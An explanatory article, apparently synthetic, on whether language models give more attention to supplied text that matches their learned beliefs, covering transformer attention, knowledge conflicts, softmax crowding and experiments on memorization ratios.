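# Do language models give more attention to text that matches what they already believe, and does this cause confident errors?

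## How a language model uses learned knowledge and supplied text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers questions using knowledge it picked up in training and any text supplied with the question, such as a web page, a company manual or passages from a search engine. Usually the two sources agree, or only one contains the answer. When they disagree, the model's answer can follow either, and researchers have spent several years studying which one it follows and when.

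One hypothesis is that models give more weight to supplied text that agrees with what they learned, even when that text is irrelevant to the question, and that this causes confident wrong answers. The human parallel is confirmation bias, which means giving evidence more weight than a prior belief justifies because the evidence agrees with that belief. Testing the hypothesis requires some knowledge of how a model works.

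### Tokens, probabilities and parametric knowledge

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". A model might put 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". The program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A model answers questions in the same way. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", then "Charles" should be a probable next token, and "Darwin" should be probable after "Charles".

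The model can name Darwin without looking anything up because its developers trained it on a vast amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the real next token a little more probable each time. Predicting the end of a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* is easier if the weights somehow encode Virginia Woolf's name. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model learned in this way and can state without being given any text. A prompt, the text that a user submits, changes only the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer, not the weights.

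### Answering from documents

Parametric knowledge goes out of date, and some of it was wrong from the start. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named a now common remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program searches a document collection for passages that seem relevant to the question, and the model answers with those passages in its input. Replacing the collection with a newer one updates the system without retraining the model. Text supplied along with a question is called context.

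RAG can correct a model's old answer only if the retrieved passage outweighs it, so researchers studying this process need to know the old answer. They usually get it by asking the question "closed-book", without any documents. The reply is the model's parametric answer. They then ask again with documents. A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the documents and the parametric answer.

Asking a model a question without supplied text (closed-book) is a rough way to find out what it believes. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models of that year for an answer and a passage of supporting background. They then repeated the question, giving each model its own passage as the only evidence. A firmly held answer should stay the same, and most did. But on PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places, Llama2-70B changed its answer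 in 2.3% of cases and Vicuna-33B in 16.6%. Xie and colleagues suspected that the models found competing answers about equally plausible in these cases, and dropped those questions. Closed-book answers were also often wrong. GPT-4 got 50.8% of PopQA right, and Llama2-7B got 24.1%. Calling a model's closed-book answer its "belief" is therefore a loose use of the word.

### Coldplay and Beyoncé

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model keeping its learned answer when the supplied text contradicts it. The model was asked who the main performer was at "this year's" halftime show, the concert in the middle of the Super Bowl. Without any supplied text, it answered Beyoncé. It then received a passage saying that the British band Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 show, with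 Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as special guests. The correct answer was Coldplay, but the model still answered Beyoncé.

Kortukov and colleagues found that a model is more likely to keep a wrong parametric answer when that answer appears in the context. They called this parametric bias. A single case like the Super Bowl example cannot separate the influence of learned knowledge from ordinary misreading. Doing so requires comparisons across many questions. The question does not identify the year, so without the passage the model could only guess, and Beyoncé had headlined an earlier Super Bowl. The passage mentions that too, so the word "headlined" appears close to both names, and a careless reader with no prior opinion might also have picked Beyoncé.

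Text can match the parametric answer by stating it outright, offering evidence for it, or merely mentioning it. The Coldplay passage is a weak match because it only mentions Beyoncé, and it contradicts the claim that she was the main performer.

### One attention head, step by step

Most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. In the attention step, units called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's.

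When a prompt contains the Coldplay passage, then the question, then "Answer:", the model must produce the first token of its reply from the vector at the final colon. At that position, numbered $i$, a head works as follows.

It first multiplies the vectors by three matrices learned in training. The current vector $x_i$ gives a query, $q_i = x_i W^Q$. Every vector $x_j$ up to and including the current one gives a key, $k_j = x_j W^K$, and a value, $v_j = x_j W^V$. Loosely, the query describes what sort of information would be useful at this point, a key describes what sort of information a token contains, and a value is the content that can be taken from that token.

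The head then scores each token by taking the dot product of the query with that token's key: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The more closely the two vectors line up, the higher the score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key, keeps long vectors from producing huge scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would hamper training. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share:

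$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $j$.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the weights are to the scores. If we ignore the rest of the prompt and the scores at the colon are 2 for "Coldplay", 1 for "Beyoncé" and 0 for one other token, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the score of "Beyoncé" from 1 to 3 increases its weight to 0.71 and lowers the weight of "Coldplay" to 0.26, although the score of "Coldplay" hasn't changed. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that the ratio between two weights grows exponentially with the difference between their scores. Each extra point of difference multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

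The attention score depends on how closely a query and a key align, and training shaped both. The formula has no term for truth, or for relevance in the ordinary sense.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original transformer, each with its own matrices. It joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of the same textbook, say that models have from 12 to 96 or more layers, so a model can have hundreds or thousands of heads. "The attention that a passage receives" is therefore always a summary. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, add up the weights across heads and average them over layers, which can hide one head that concentrates on a single name. A large weight also doesn't guarantee influence, because the token's value vector may contribute nothing to either answer.

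### Feed-forward layers and the residual stream

After the attention step comes a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the other positions. In the original design it is a short calculation:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the $\max$ replaces every negative number with zero, and the second matrix returns the vector to 512 numbers. Many researchers think that feed-forward layers supply much of a model's parametric knowledge. On that view, once the vector at the colon represents something like "performer, Super Bowl halftime show", a feed-forward layer can push it towards "Beyoncé" without using the passage. Attention layers could also supply some of this knowledge, since training shapes their matrices too.

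Jurafsky and Martin describe each position as having a residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's vector. In each layer, the attention heads take the stream as input and add their output to it, then the feed-forward layer does the same with the new total. A rescaling step before each part keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities.

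We can't tell from the answer alone where it came from, because the model adds the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward layers into one sum. The model might answer "Beyoncé" because a head copied the name from the passage, because a feed-forward layer supplied the name from training, or because the two contributions added up. It might even answer "Beyoncé" while most of the attention is on "Coldplay".

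### Two senses of hallucination

People often call such wrong answers hallucinations, but that word has two senses. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the older sense to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summaries extended it to any statement that the source document does not support, even if it is true. As models improved, people also began to use the word for fluent statements that are false about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for a departure from the supplied text and "factuality hallucination" for a falsehood about the world.

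Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count this as a hallucination, while one who works on open-ended question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers specify, for every evaluation, what counts as true and which source takes priority in a conflict. *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The definition doesn't clearly classify output when the input and the training data contradict each other, as in a knowledge conflict.

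In the Coldplay case the two senses agree because the passage is accurate, so the answer "Beyoncé" is both unfaithful to the passage and false. Many experiments instead use invented passages that contradict something the model had right. In those experiments, a model that keeps its parametric answer is unfaithful but correct. Hallucination rates from the two kinds of experiment therefore measure different failures.

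### Confident wording and computed probability

Suppose that, after processing the passage, a model assigns "Beyoncé" a probability of 0.48 and "Coldplay" 0.45. A program that picks the most probable token prints "Beyoncé", and the reply looks the same as it would if the probability were 0.99. These systems normally write without hedging, so readers can tell little from the wording about how close the two probabilities were.

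Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, or they can read the probability it computed for its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calls these verbalized confidence and token confidence, and earlier comparisons disagree about which better predicts accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test on which its main models were right 16 to 29% of the time. Average verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence. This may be partly because a model computes the two separately. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at the position that produces the first token of the answer did not affect the confidence the model then stated.

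A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. A confident error doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because a well-calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis about matching text joins four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Matching text wins more often in the answers.** The model should keep "Beyoncé" more often when her name is in the passage than when it is absent. Experimenters can test this from outside, by changing the context and counting answers.
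2. **Matching text receives more attention.** The weights on "Beyoncé" should be higher than those on a comparable name that the model did not favour beforehand. Finding out means opening the model and reading the weights, with position held constant, since tokens near the start and end of a prompt tend to draw more attention than those in the middle.
3. **The attention causes the preference.** Higher weights could simply accompany an answer that the feed-forward layers had already settled. To show a cause, someone has to change the weights and see whether the answer changes too.
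4. **The result is a confident error.** The matching text should make a wrong answer more certain than it would otherwise be, by a stated measure of confidence and to a degree that the model's accuracy does not justify.

Researchers seldom assert all four together. They mostly write of "confirmation bias", as Xie and colleagues do, or of "parametric bias", Kortukov and colleagues' term for what they regard as a type of confirmation bias. Both terms describe patterns in answers without specifying what the attention heads are doing. Mohsin and colleagues come closer to the full chain when they argue that attention to misleading passages produces "confident but erroneous reasoning". However, their misleading passages are ones that resemble the question, whether or not they match the parametric answer. They also treat a passage's share of the attention as its share of influence on the answer,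 which ignores the content of the value vectors and whatever the feed-forward layers add.

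## Theory: how attention could favour text that matches the model's beliefs

Mohsin and colleagues explain how attention could land on a passage that resembles the question. For the hypothesis to hold, attention would also have to depend on whether the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. This could happen in four steps:

1. As the model processes the question, its layers add learned associations to the vectors of the question's tokens. Experiments support this.
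2. These associations reach the last position, so queries there partly encode the answer the model would give without documents. Researchers have found individual heads with queries that encode a predicted token.
3. Tokens that name this answer have keys that line up with such queries, so they get higher scores. As a general rule, this is conjecture.
4. Softmax turns a small lead in score into a large lead in attention weight. This follows from the formula.

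In this section, matching text means any text that names the parametric answer, even in passing, because a head scores tokens rather than claims.

### Learned associations in the question

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). They used about 1,200 facts that each model got right. To find out what a vector in the middle of the network encoded, they converted it into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. For the vector at the last token of "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of these associations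 came from early feed-forward layers.

When Geva and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the sentence, which specifies the kind of fact, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the kind of fact first and then take the matching association from the subject. Attention heads extracted the association in about 70% of predictions.

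*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that extract the same associations from a subject in every context, even when they are irrelevant to the question. With the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still extracted "basketball". If these associations then shaped queries, the model could give more attention to a passage about basketball when answering a question about nationality. Neither paper tested this, because the prompts were short sentences with no passages.

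Timing is also a problem for this mechanism. Geva and colleagues found that the answer reached the last position only in the upper layers. Heads in lower layers attend to the passage before then, so their queries can't yet contain the answer. The mechanism would have to work mainly through later heads, or through associations that the question's tokens pick up earlier.

### Do matching keys score higher?

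Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a single attention head to pick out one of 16 items by comparing hidden features of the items with those of a "selector". When they swapped these features between the keys of two items, all the attention moved from one item to the other. They also found such features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including some that represent categories of things. A query that encodes "Beyoncé" would therefore raise the attention score of "Beyoncé" in any head whose matrices match that feature in queries with the same feature in keys. Training could also produce heads that ignore the feature or give it a lower score.

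The closest evidence for the conjecture comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked it when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They split the model's vectors into features, patterns of activity that they could label, and found a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of 1945. The heads that carried the answer to the last position attended to this feature. Part of this attention did not depend on the question, so these heads tend to attend to apparently correct answers in general. Weakening the feature on 1945 and adding it to another option changed the model's answer.

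The model can identify 1945 as correct only from its parametric knowledge, so a mistaken belief might attract attention in the same way. However, these were bare answer options in a question that the model got right, and a retrieved passage gives the model much more information.

Text that conflicts with the model's beliefs can also attract attention. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some heads, which they called concordance heads, attended from "yellow" back to "banana". When the question said "red", a different set, the discordance heads, attended to "banana" instead. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from yes to no. Adding up attention over all heads could hide both effects.

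*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to earlier text matching the model's prediction and then makes that prediction less likely. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head's query encodes this prediction, so it attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues checked this against the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a query encoding a token scored highest against that same token's key. For 84.70%, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose scores fell most. They estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

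*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found the same pattern in three other models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and identified one such head in each. From the last position, these heads gave an average of 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention, respectively, to a repeated name while lowering its score. A researcher who looked only at attention weights would conclude that the heads favoured the name.

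Model size and training may also matter. In *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), most models gave earlier occurrences of a target word more than an even share of attention, but the largest instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models gave them less. Both experiments studied repeated words, however, and a repeated word is not necessarily the one the model believes is the answer.

### From a lead in score to a share of attention

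Suppose that matching text does score higher. In the softmax formula, all the weights share one denominator, $Z$, which cancels when we compare two tokens $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b} = \frac{e^{s_a}/Z}{e^{s_b}/Z} = e^{s_a - s_b}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If one token leads $n-1$ others by $\Delta$, and the others all have equal scores, its share of the attention is

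$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

If ten tokens have equal scores and one of them is "Beyoncé", that token gets 10% of the attention. If its score is 1 higher than the others, it gets $2.72/(2.72+9)$, or 23%. If its score is 2 higher, it gets $7.39/(7.39+9)$, or 45%, and the other nine tokens get about 6% each.

Mohsin and colleagues use the exponential ratio to argue that distraction is inherent in softmax. But the ratio depends only on the difference between two tokens' scores, so a lead of 2 would give "Coldplay" or a comma the same relative advantage as "Beyoncé". Whether "Beyoncé" has the lead depends on the matrices learned in training, so it can't be determined from the ratio alone.

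### The "attention–relevance mismatch"

Mohsin and colleagues go on to connect attention with answers. They call the weight that the question's tokens give to a retrieved passage $d_i$, added up across heads and averaged over layers, its attention mass, $a_i$. They then write the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $q$ as

$$P(y \mid q, D) = \sum_i a_i \, P(y \mid q, d_i)$$

where $D$ is the set of passages and $P(y \mid q, d_i)$ is the probability the model would give the answer if it had only passage $d_i$. An "attention–relevance mismatch" occurs when a misleading passage has as much mass as a relevant one, or more. Suppose the relevant passage alone would give "Coldplay" a probability of 0.9 and the misleading one alone would give it 0.1. With masses of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture gives "Coldplay" 0.66. With 0.4 and 0.6, it gives 0.42.

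The equation is best understood as an analogy for how a distracting passage might influence the answer, because a transformer doesn't compute it. Each head averages value vectors, which are not predictions, and dozens of further layers transform the result before the model produces any probabilities. The masses don't generally add up to 1, whereas the weights in a mixture must. The equation also fails whenever an answer depends on two passages together. If one passage says that Super Bowl 50 took place in 2016 and another says that Coldplay headlined Super Bowl 50, neither alone is enough to say who headlined in 2016. Mixing the two separate predictions would still give a poor guess, but a model that reads both passages can answer.

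It is unclear how common the mismatch is. Mohsin and colleagues cite experiments in which one irrelevant passage reduced accuracy by up to 30%, and passages closer in meaning to the question did more damage. But *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) averaged attention scores over layers, heads and tokens and found that the average was a strong signal of which passages were relevant. *AttnComp* (2025) measured 16 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that more attention went to the first token of the prompt as the retrieved documents were made less relevant, so those heads, at least, did not have to spread their attention over irrelevant text.

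For conflicts between documents and memory, Mohsin and colleagues propose a "trust weight", $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big[\lambda \, s_{\text{param}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{ctx}}(y)\big]$$

Here $s_{\text{param}}$ is an answer's score when the model has no documents, and $s_{\text{ctx}}$ is its score when the model has them. They report that $\lambda$ is high for well-known facts and low when the model is unsure, which fits the idea that familiar beliefs are harder to overturn. But the formula doesn't describe a computation inside the model. The model gives the answer with the highest $s_{\text{ctx}}$, which already reflects everything the model learned in training, so taken literally $\lambda$ is 0 for every question. Values above 0 would describe a separate program that blended the outputs of two runs.

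Their test of which source wins has a related problem. It measures the parametric answer's lead over the documents' answer, first without the documents and then with them, and subtracts the second lead from the first. The sign of the difference is supposed to show which source wins. Suppose the parametric answer, "Beyoncé", leads "Coldplay" by 5 without the passage. If it still leads by 1 with the passage, memory wins and the difference is 4. If it trails by 1, the passage wins and the difference is 6. The difference is positive in both cases, so its sign doesn't identify the winner, although its size is a useful measure of how far the passage moved the model.

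### Softmax crowding

The worked example had ten tokens, while a prompt with retrieved passages can have thousands. Rearranging the formula for a token's share gives the lead it needs to hold a share $p$:

$$\Delta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If the lead stays the same, the share shrinks towards zero:

| Tokens | Share with a lead of 2 | Lead needed for half the attention |
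|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.73% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 9.2 |

Mohsin and colleagues call this softmax crowding. They prove a version in which the irrelevant tokens' scores vary at random, and the logarithm remains. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that crowding must eventually affect every such head in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the scores can't grow without limit. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores on a file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a gap of 5.7, a head can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one of 4,000 tokens. The widest gap in Gemma 2B was 14.8, enough to put nearly all the attention on one token, so a few heads could still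 pick out one name in a long document.

Real scores are not equal, however, and growth with the logarithm of prompt length is only one possibility. Hayase and Karakida (2026) showed in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that crowding depends on how many tokens score close to the top one. Some models counter it by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with prompt length. In tests of Qwen-7B-Chat on long texts, the best factor grew roughly as the logarithm of the length, raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small model that they trained from scratch, the power was 0.4 to 0.5. Replacing softmax can avoid the problem. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the required lead does not grow with length.

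Extra filler in a prompt doesn't make attention favour matching text. The ratio between the attention weights on "Beyoncé" and "Coldplay" depends only on the gap between their scores, so filler lowers both weights in the same proportion. Filler could still help the parametric answer indirectly. If the passage contributes less to the sum at the last position, the feed-forward layers' contribution there counts for more. A model might then keep its old answer more often in long prompts, even without preferring text that agrees with it.

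### The rival theory: frequent associations win

Models may make confident errors even without text that matches their beliefs, because an association that was common in training may dominate the answer even when the prompt points elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on questions about invented facts and varied how far one kind of example outnumbered another, from 10 to 1 up to 100 to 1. They then measured how often the models gave the common kind's answer to a question of the rare kind, relative to how well they had learned the common kind. For questions about when an event happened, this rate rose from 46% to 71% in Llama-2-7B and from 24% to 46% in GPT-J as the imbalance grew. Because the experimenters set the ratio themselves, this is good evidence that imbalance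 causes such errors, at least in the small models of that time.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In the theory, the prompt activates two competing paths from a cue to an answer. The shortcut runs from "50 meters" to walking, which is common in training text, and the correct path runs from "car wash" to driving. Their main theorem says roughly that

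$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \times \frac{c_s}{c_*} \gtrsim 1$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ are the training frequencies of the shortcut and the correct path, and $c_s$ and $c_*$ are the probabilities that each path gives to its own answer.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that, once the prompt has activated the two cues, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weight. They also assume that the shortcut is more common than the correct path and at least as confident, so the shortcut has to dominate. They acknowledge this and prove a weaker result in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to a factor $B$. The odds of the shortcut path are then at least the ratio of training frequencies divided by $B^2$. If $B$ is 5, a ratio of 100 gives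 odds of at least 4 to 1, but a ratio of 10 is too low to guarantee that the shortcut dominates. Bayes' rule also multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so dominance by a strong prior isn't always a mistake.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory with TrapQA, a two-part question set. The first part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The model reads a description that fits both, then a fact that rules one out, and must name the other. Models from four families, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort, were wrong on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions. Ignorance of the decisive fact was only part of the reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort correctly answered two separate questions about that fact for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases.

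When the prompt also included profiles of both scientists, errors almost disappeared. The highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. This condition is the closest to answering from retrieved documents, and the result counts against any strong claim that learned associations override the context.

The second part, with 500 everyday choices like the car wash, fits the theory better. Every prompt contained the decisive constraint, but Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model in 36.4%. The results may differ because a profile states the needed fact outright, whereas the car-wash problem requires the model to work out what the constraint implies.

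TrapQA doesn't measure frequency in the training data, because the companies don't publish that data. Hu and colleagues used fame as a rough substitute, based on the length, page views and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort erred on 17% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 34% when he or she was not, which goes against a simple preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues suggest that the link between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field matters instead. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence for it.

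The models often stated high confidence in their wrong answers. DeepSeek's chat model gave an average confidence of 85 out of 100 for both correct and wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort distinguished them somewhat better, averaging 72 for correct answers and 62 for wrong ones. Confident errors can therefore arise without any passage that agrees with the model.

### Where the two theories differ

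Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured attention, and the two theories could both be partly right. Attention heads help to recall facts from training, so frequent associations may exert some of their influence through attention. Both theories also lead us to expect more errors when the wrong association is stronger. Showing that models cling to popular answers therefore doesn't help to choose between them. The experiments in this table would, if we take the frequency theory in its strict form, where the context has no effect on the competition:

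| Experiment | If attention favours matching text | If training frequency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the wrong parametric answer in the passage, or mention another wrong answer instead | The model keeps the parametric answer more often in the first case | It keeps the parametric answer equally often |
| Compare attention to the two names at the same place in the passage | The parametric answer gets more | No consistent difference |
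| Block attention to the mention, leaving the question alone | The error becomes less common | The error persists |
| Add irrelevant filler to the prompt | The effect of the mention shrinks | The error persists |

The weaker form of the frequency theory, with the factor $B$, allows a mention to shift the odds, so the first experiment alone can't rule it out. Blocking attention is a more direct test, but a negative result could be misleading. McDougall and colleagues found that when they disabled the heads that copy a name to the output, other heads partly made up for the loss. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to change a simple completion. If an error survives the blocking of one or two heads, intervention studies have to check whether attention still caused it through other heads.

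## Behavioural experiments: passages that support the model's own answer

To test whether models' answers agree with matching text more often, researchers give a model passages on both sides of a question and count how often it takes each side. In this section, matching text means a passage that argues for the parametric answer, the strongest kind of match.

### Building a fair conflict

Early experimenters created passages that contradicted a model's answer by replacing names in true passages. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." A model may reject such a passage because it is incoherent, so the result is little guide to how the model treats credible evidence.

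Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write the opposing passages from scratch. The supporting passage was the background each model gave with its closed-book answer. For PopQA, the researchers replaced the model's answer with another of the same type, such as Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and ChatGPT wrote a paragraph in favour of the new answer. For StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, they reversed the model's answer.

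The researchers then applied two filters. First, a separate program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checked that each passage supported its answer. It was right on 99% of the 200 examples they examined by hand. Second, they dropped the questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own passage. This left between 3,787 PopQA questions (for Vicuna-33B) and 9,544 (for GPT-4). Every remaining supporting passage had therefore already led the model to its original answer, but opposing passages did not have to pass an equivalent test.

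Finally, each model chose between the parametric answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". Xie and colleagues summarised the choices with a measure from earlier work, the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c}$$

Here $f_m$ is the number of times the model gave the parametric answer, and $f_c$ is the number of times it gave the opposing one. A ratio of 50% means the model gave each answer equally often. The formula excludes "Uncertain" replies, so a model that often replies "Uncertain" can have the same ratio as one that rarely does.

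### Passages on both sides

The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for four of the eight models. Each column heading gives the number of supporting passages, then the number of opposing ones.

| Model | 0 v 2 | 1 v 2 | 1 v 1 | 2 v 2 | 2 v 1 | 2 v 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
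| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 98.6% |

The models nearly always gave up their answers when both passages contradicted them. The one-sided filter therefore can't have given the supporting passages much of an advantage, because the opposing passages were almost as persuasive on their own.

With one passage on each side, GPT-4's ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4%. An impartial reader's ratio would also rise, from near zero to 50%, so most of GPT-4's increase is not evidence of the strong confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues infer from such rises. Distance from 50% is the better measure of preference, and for GPT-4 it was 15 points. ChatGPT, at 43.0%, slightly favoured the opposing passage. Six of the eight models were above 50%, but only GPT-4 was above 60%, and its ratio was 61.9% in the same condition of the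 experiment on passage order. Preferences were stronger on StrategyQA, where ratios with balanced passages ranged from 50.0% for ChatGPT to 87.0% for Vicuna-7B.

Another check uses unequal numbers of passages. When two passages opposed GPT-4's answer and one supported it, the model kept its answer in 50.3% of cases. When two supported the answer and one opposed it, the model gave it up in only 9.0%. An impartial model would do both equally often. For ChatGPT the figures were 30.0% and 13.8%, so it did lean towards its own answer here. Llama2-70B leaned slightly the other way, with 21.6% and 27.1%. But some of the added passages came from Wikipedia, so the kind of text changed along with the number of passages.

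A ratio above 50% is not necessarily a mistake, since a model may have good grounds for its prior belief. The belief-updating studies address whether it does.

A more recent experiment found a preference of similar size. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have more than one acceptable answer. Each model received one passage that agreed with its belief and one that contradicted it, and the right response was to report both answers. On average, 37.4% of the models' errors gave only the answer they already believed (the parametric answer), 23.1% gave only the opposing answer, and 39.4% gave neither. Among errors that gave one of the two answers, 62% gave the parametric one, a figure called the memorization ratio. This ratio covers only errors, and an average over six models can hide large differences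 between them. Repeating the opposing passage several times was enough to reverse the preference, with 14.6% of errors then giving only the parametric answer and 48.1% only the opposing one.

### Order and irrelevant passages

For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than whether they agreed with the model. Xie and colleagues compared the two orders in four models, again with one passage on each side. The first two columns of figures are their memorization ratios on PopQA. The last two, calculated from these, show how often the model's answer followed the supporting passage and how often it followed the later passage, averaged over both orders.

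| Model | Supporting passage first | Opposing passage first | Supporting passage wins | Later passage wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 43% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 62% | 51% |
| PaLM2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 55% | 67% |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 58% | 75% |

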